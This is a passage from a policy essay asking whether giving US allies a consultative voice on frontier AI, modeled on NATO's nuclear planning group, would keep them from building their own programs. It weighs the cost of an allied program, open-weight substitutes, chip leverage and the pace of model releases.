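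| Substitutes | Nothing comparable to download | Open-weight models some months behind | Weaker, for the same reason |
| Coercion and norms | A treaty, and American demands for restraint | No treaty, but American control over chips | Weaker |
| Allied leverage | Bases, aircraft and pilots | Chipmaking machines, memory chips and data centers | Stronger, if allies can use it |
| Speed | Years between major changes | Months between model generations | Weaker |

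### Protection in reserve and services in daily use

A nuclear guarantee protects an ally without anyone firing a weapon. West Germany relied on one for decades without learning whether a US president would honor it. AI, however, is useful only while people run it, so a hospital or bank that loses access to a model notices the same day.

Leicht's *Import Imperatives* describes three ways a foreign supplier can fail an importer. It can raise its prices or quietly provide a worse model. It can run short of computing power and serve other customers first. Or it can cut the importer off. A country cannot stockpile AI services as it can oil, so it feels a shortage immediately.

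A cutoff is also much easier to survive than a failed nuclear guarantee. An ally that loses a model for 18 days can judge how the patron behaved and adjust its plans, but it may not get that chance if its nuclear protector fails to defend it. Allies therefore have less urgent reason to build their own AI than their own nuclear weapons. But they will also see the patron's reliability tested far more often, and meetings are unlikely to reassure them if the patron proves unreliable.

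An AI program can also cover its costs in peacetime. Allas (2026), in *AI and sovereignty*, compares technological independence to an insurance policy, except that some of it brings benefits even if the feared event never happens. A domestic industry builds knowledge, skills and bargaining power. Governments that considered building a bomb could not expect to sell it. An economics ministry may want an AI lab for the jobs and exports, and a consultative voice in Washington would not remove that motive.

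### Decisions inside companies

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and safety work. NATO's planning group at least met with the government that controlled the weapons, but a committee of American and allied officials would have had no chance to discuss Anthropic's decision unless the company had told the American members beforehand.

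A voice should do most for allies who fear reckless decisions, but in AI companies make most of those.

Allies could instead approach the developers. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, Leicht suggested that other democracies should offer better conditions to American developers at odds with their government, which would give the labs a hedge and the allies some leverage.

The June cutoff still offers one argument for giving allies a voice in Washington. According to *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), the administration acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons and did not seriously consider the effects on allies. Consultation can correct an oversight more easily than a conflict of interest, because an official who has to hear from London and Tokyo before issuing an order will at least know how it would affect them. Leicht is more pessimistic and concludes that no economic incentive truly binds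 an administration like this one.

He also expects the US government to become more involved in the labs, by taking equity stakes in them and linking them with the intelligence agencies. If it does, the nuclear comparison will fit better, because allies will be dealing with the government that makes the decisions.

### What a frontier program would cost

West Germany and Italy could have built a bomb with the industry they had. Frontier AI is much harder for allies to build. Five American companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI, according to Brookings. In July the European Commission invited bids for up to seven large AI computing centers, called gigafactories, backed by up to €10 billion of public money. The EU had earlier talked of €20 billion.

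Leicht used to argue that middle powers could not build frontier models. After the June cutoff, he estimated what it would take if they were determined to. He warns that his figures could be far off, but thinks they are the right order of magnitude.

| Item, over four years | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, with data centers | 275–300 |
| Payments to voters, regions and industries that might object | 80 |
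| Staff, including a few hundred million each for the founders | 65 |
| Buying teams and technology from existing companies | 25 |
| Computing power until the new data centers open | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Foreign coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
| Total | About 500 |

Together, South Korea's frontier project and the European lab announced in December come to about 1 percent of this. Yet $125 billion a year is slightly less than those five American companies each planned to spend, on average, in 2026. In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht said a broad group of rich democracies could afford it, though he doubted that any treasury would agree to pay its share. He expected the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay.

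He thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely members. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, given their ties to the United States and their need for its security guarantees. If he is right, American military protection already discourages some of the most capable allies from joining, regardless of how much say they have over AI.

Others think pooling could work with less money. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, which summarizes the proposal by Abecassis and colleagues, compares training a model to writing a book and using it to printing copies. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so countries could share that cost and then each run the model on their own computers. Talent is less of an obstacle than money, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the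 United States and China. The article also cites DeepSeek and Mistral, whose models came close to the leading ones despite lower spending.

Leicht considers the low published costs of Chinese models misleading because they cover only the final training run, leaving out earlier experiments, further training afterwards, and the running of the developer's own coding agents. The computing power available for pooling is also modest. The article expected five gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, or around 500,000 chips in total, which is a sixth of Leicht's estimate. Brookings now expects the first gigafactories to open around the middle of 2028.

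A cheaper plan is to build a lab that stays a few months behind the frontier. Leicht thinks such a lab would fail when its country needed it most. The lab could no longer study the best American models or train on their answers if the United States locked them away, and as long as they are for sale, the country can buy them instead. He therefore still prefers import deals, with less advanced models kept for emergencies. guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, replies that setting the bar at $500 billion risks becoming "a case for doing nothing."

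If Leicht is even roughly right about the cost, it is enough to explain why most allies are absent from the frontier. The cost also weakens the allies' voice. A bomb built in 1960 could still deter an enemy ten years later, and a country could stay a few years away from a bomb by keeping its reactors and scientists. A frontier model is out of date within months, so an ally that pauses falls further behind. Its threat to build becomes less believable each year, which, by Clark and colleagues' reasoning, gives the patron less reason to listen.

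### Models an ally can download

An ally can obtain a slightly outdated AI model for free, which was never possible with a nuclear deterrent. Dubach, in *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline?*, cites a June 2026 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that models with published weights trailed the best closed ones by about four months. Brookings notes that Chinese models that are nearly as capable cost very little to obtain, which weakens the commercial case for spending heavily on another general-purpose model.

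Allas sees this as normal. Countries that lose an import can usually find a near-substitute, make the product another way, fall back on older technology or, at great expense, rebuild the industry. How well this works for AI depends on the task. A town hall can summarize letters without the newest model, but an agency looking for flaws in the power grid's software may need a model at least as good as the attackers'.

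Substitutes reduce an ally's interest in building whether or not it has a voice. In the invented example behind the decision rule, if substitutes cut the value of American access from 100 to 50, the expected benefit of a program falls from 9 to 6. That is below the cost of 8, so the ally does not build even without a voice.

But the substitutes may not last. Leicht points out that Chinese companies could stop publishing their weights once other countries depend on them. In *Europe 2031*, a widely read scenario of Europe's decline, Washington and Beijing ban open models outright, according to Frederike's *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*. An ally would keep the files it had already downloaded, but these would become outdated, and it would still need chips to run them. Someone in Washington who wants allies to avoid Chinese technology may also not welcome restraint that relies on Chinese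 models.

### No treaty, but control over chips

West Germany's seat in the planning group was part of a larger bargain, and a treaty and the fear of losing American protection probably did more than the seat to dissuade it from building nuclear weapons. In AI, an ally can train any model it likes without breaking a treaty or promise, and without facing inspections.

The United States could still stop most programs by withholding chips. Its Foreign Direct Product Rule extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Leicht adds that a new lab would depend at first on American coding agents, and that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier models. Washington could also retaliate with tariffs or by sharing less intelligence. Nvidia might resist a chip ban because it wants many customers, and it has influence with the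 administration.

The United States may become less tolerant of separate projects. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain initiative. Under the draft, members could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own." The immediate target was a new Chinese-led organization, but Brookings reads the wording as broad enough to cover allied projects that have nothing to do with China. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

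If Washington did use chips to stop an allied program, the restraint would come from coercion, though a consultative seat might make it easier to accept, as it may have done in Bonn. The United States is asking its allies for little restraint on AI, so they cannot trade a promise not to build for a seat.

### What allies supply

Some allies have strengths in the AI supply chain that give Washington a reason to consult them. These include ASML's monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines, South Korea's lead in the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and Japan's wafers, materials and production equipment. Countries with spare electricity can offer sites for data centers, which take 18 to 24 months to build, as Leicht told 80,000 Hours. RAND Europe (2025) advised the EU to build infrastructure that would let it negotiate continued access to frontier models instead of trying to make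 everything itself.

NATO host countries had a practical veto because of what they supplied, so these assets ought to make a voice in AI more effective. The best evidence on whether they do comes from a Dutch case. Between 2022 and 2024, the United States pressed the Netherlands to stop selling China a type of ASML machine one step below the most advanced. A former policy lead at Britain's AI Security Institute interviewed senior officials from both governments who had been involved, and published the first results in *Challenges to Chokepoints*.

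The Dutch did less well than it first appears. The United States put controls on its own companies first, partly to show that it would share the burden. The Dutch controls came months after the two governments reached a deal in January 2023, and ASML kept shipping machines to China under license until the following January. But the interviews showed that the governments had agreed on the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked some of the licenses soon after the US government learned how many machines were going to China.

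The United States could have imposed its own rules on ASML from the outset. When explaining why it held back, the former American officials mostly cited the Biden administration's belief in working with allies. None cited fear of Dutch retaliation, and several regretted not having moved faster. The administration listened to the Dutch largely because it believed in consulting allies, and a later administration may not.

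Dylan concludes that an ally has real leverage only if the stronger state cannot replace what it supplies, would suffer more than the ally from losing it, and cannot force the ally to give in by escalating. ASML meets the first condition but probably not the others. The light source in its best machines comes from San Diego. *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026) reports that less than 1 percent of the company's 2025 revenue came from Europe. When a bill in Congress threatened to extend American controls to nearly everything ASML makes, the Dutch government sent a trade delegation to lobby against it.

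Allies might do better by acting together. Leicht imagines a coalition that would withhold machines, materials and memory chips if the United States stopped selling it AI chips. He thinks the threat might work because Washington would only have to let sales continue, and because Nvidia would lobby for the coalition. But he wants to use the threat to protect an allied frontier program. The assets that could win allies a consultative voice could also help them build their own programs, and a government that has used them for one purpose may have little left for the other.

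### The case that integration is a trap

Leicht would rather see allies offer their industries to American developers. Europe, Japan and South Korea would supply factories, machinery and data, the Americans would supply frontier models, and each side would need the other. In *Forging a Pax Silica*, he argues that German voters would accept making industrial components with American AI much more readily than an expensive attempt to build models.

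The competition economist Cristina Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, thinks this would leave Europe with less leverage than it has now. A model built into a manufacturer's operations would take in its designs, prices, contracts and correspondence, and would run on an American company's computers. It would become very difficult to replace. The gains from a partnership go to the side with better alternatives, and by then the manufacturer would have none. She doesn't expect a contract to help, because contracts rarely survive years of changing circumstances.

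Her main evidence is what happened with search engines and app stores. European businesses built on American platforms, believing that the platforms needed them and would treat them fairly. The platforms needed businesses in general but could do without any particular one. In an earlier version of the argument, *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, she calls on Europe to build its own chain of AI technology.

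One reply is that independence has disadvantages too. The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* concedes that self-sufficiency might make a country more resilient, but says it limits the country's chances of gaining influence over others. If Europe withdrew into its own market, it would have fewer companies that other countries depend on, as they do on ASML for chipmaking machines.

Another reply is that customers can keep their alternatives. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that users of AI models can switch providers instantly, so the labs will struggle to keep the profits. Leicht recommends that companies sign contracts with several suppliers and use independent software that lets them replace one model with another.

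These replies work for an AI office assistant but less well for AI in a factory. Brookings, which favors cooperation with the United States, also expects switching to become more expensive as foreign systems move from offices into machines. Having three suppliers gives little protection if one government can give orders to all three. Caffarra seems right that integration without a working alternative weakens an ally, but the alternative doesn't necessarily have to be a frontier model. A tested open-weight model running on local computers might be enough for many factories.

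Her argument also makes it harder to judge whether consultation works. An ally that had integrated deeply might hold back from building its own program only because leaving had become too expensive, but consultation would appear to have dissuaded it.

### Months instead of years

NATO took more than eighteen months to get from McNamara's proposal to a permanent committee, and three more years to adopt guidelines on first use. Nuclear forces changed slowly enough for consultation at that pace to be useful. In AI, the leading labs released about eighteen frontier models in eight months, according to the Atlantic Council's *US Leadership in the Age of AI* (2026). At that rate, they would release about forty models in the time NATO took to go from the proposal to a permanent committee.

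Governments that need weeks to agree on a position cannot consult about each model release. They could consult about rules that outlast individual models, such as how much notice allies get before a cutoff and which agencies keep their access during one. Decisions about new computing clusters also leave time for discussion, since a large data center takes well over a year to build.

Fast AI progress also hurts allied programs. Japan's Noetra project plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips and expects its main robotics model around fiscal year 2030. By then, American frontier models will have advanced by many generations. Fast progress therefore weakens both an ally's consultative voice and its main alternative, building its own program.

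### Four possible futures

Nobody knows how long progress will stay this fast or how much the best models will matter. In October 2026, Winter-Levy and colleagues published a matrix of four possible worlds that differ in the speed of progress at the frontier and in the "frontier premium," the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. The last two columns below are additions that apply these worlds to consultation.

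| World | Progress | Frontier premium | Allies' prospects of building | What a voice could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Very poor without an enormous joint project | Little, though allies would want it badly |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Better, since the target moves less | Most: help settle who gets which models |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Little need to build at the frontier | Some influence on safety, little effect on building |
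| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Little need to build at the frontier | Little that allies would miss |

A consultative voice is most likely to dissuade allies when progress is slow and the premium is large. The best models would then be worth building, a coalition might catch up in a few years, and governments would have time to agree on rules for access. These conditions are closest to those NATO faced in the 1960s.

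In Chokepoint World, the United States has a reason and the means to restrict its best models. Security agencies would press for tight limits, as they would with a weapon. Allies would fear abandonment above all, and a consultative voice without guaranteed access to the models would do little to ease that fear. The few allies able to join a project like Leicht's would have their strongest reason to do so in this scenario.

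If frontier models offer little advantage over cheap ones, allies can use the cheap ones and have little reason to build frontier models, whether or not they are consulted. Consultation could still make American releases safer without changing whether allies build their own models.

Progress is clearly fast in late 2026, but it is harder to say whether the premium is large. Leicht told Reed that a four-month lag might hardly matter where a new product takes two years to reach the market. It would matter much more if companies could use each improvement to find the next one sooner, or patent inventions before their rivals discovered them. That lag could then put allies in Chokepoint World, where they would most want a say and the United States would be least willing to give them real influence.
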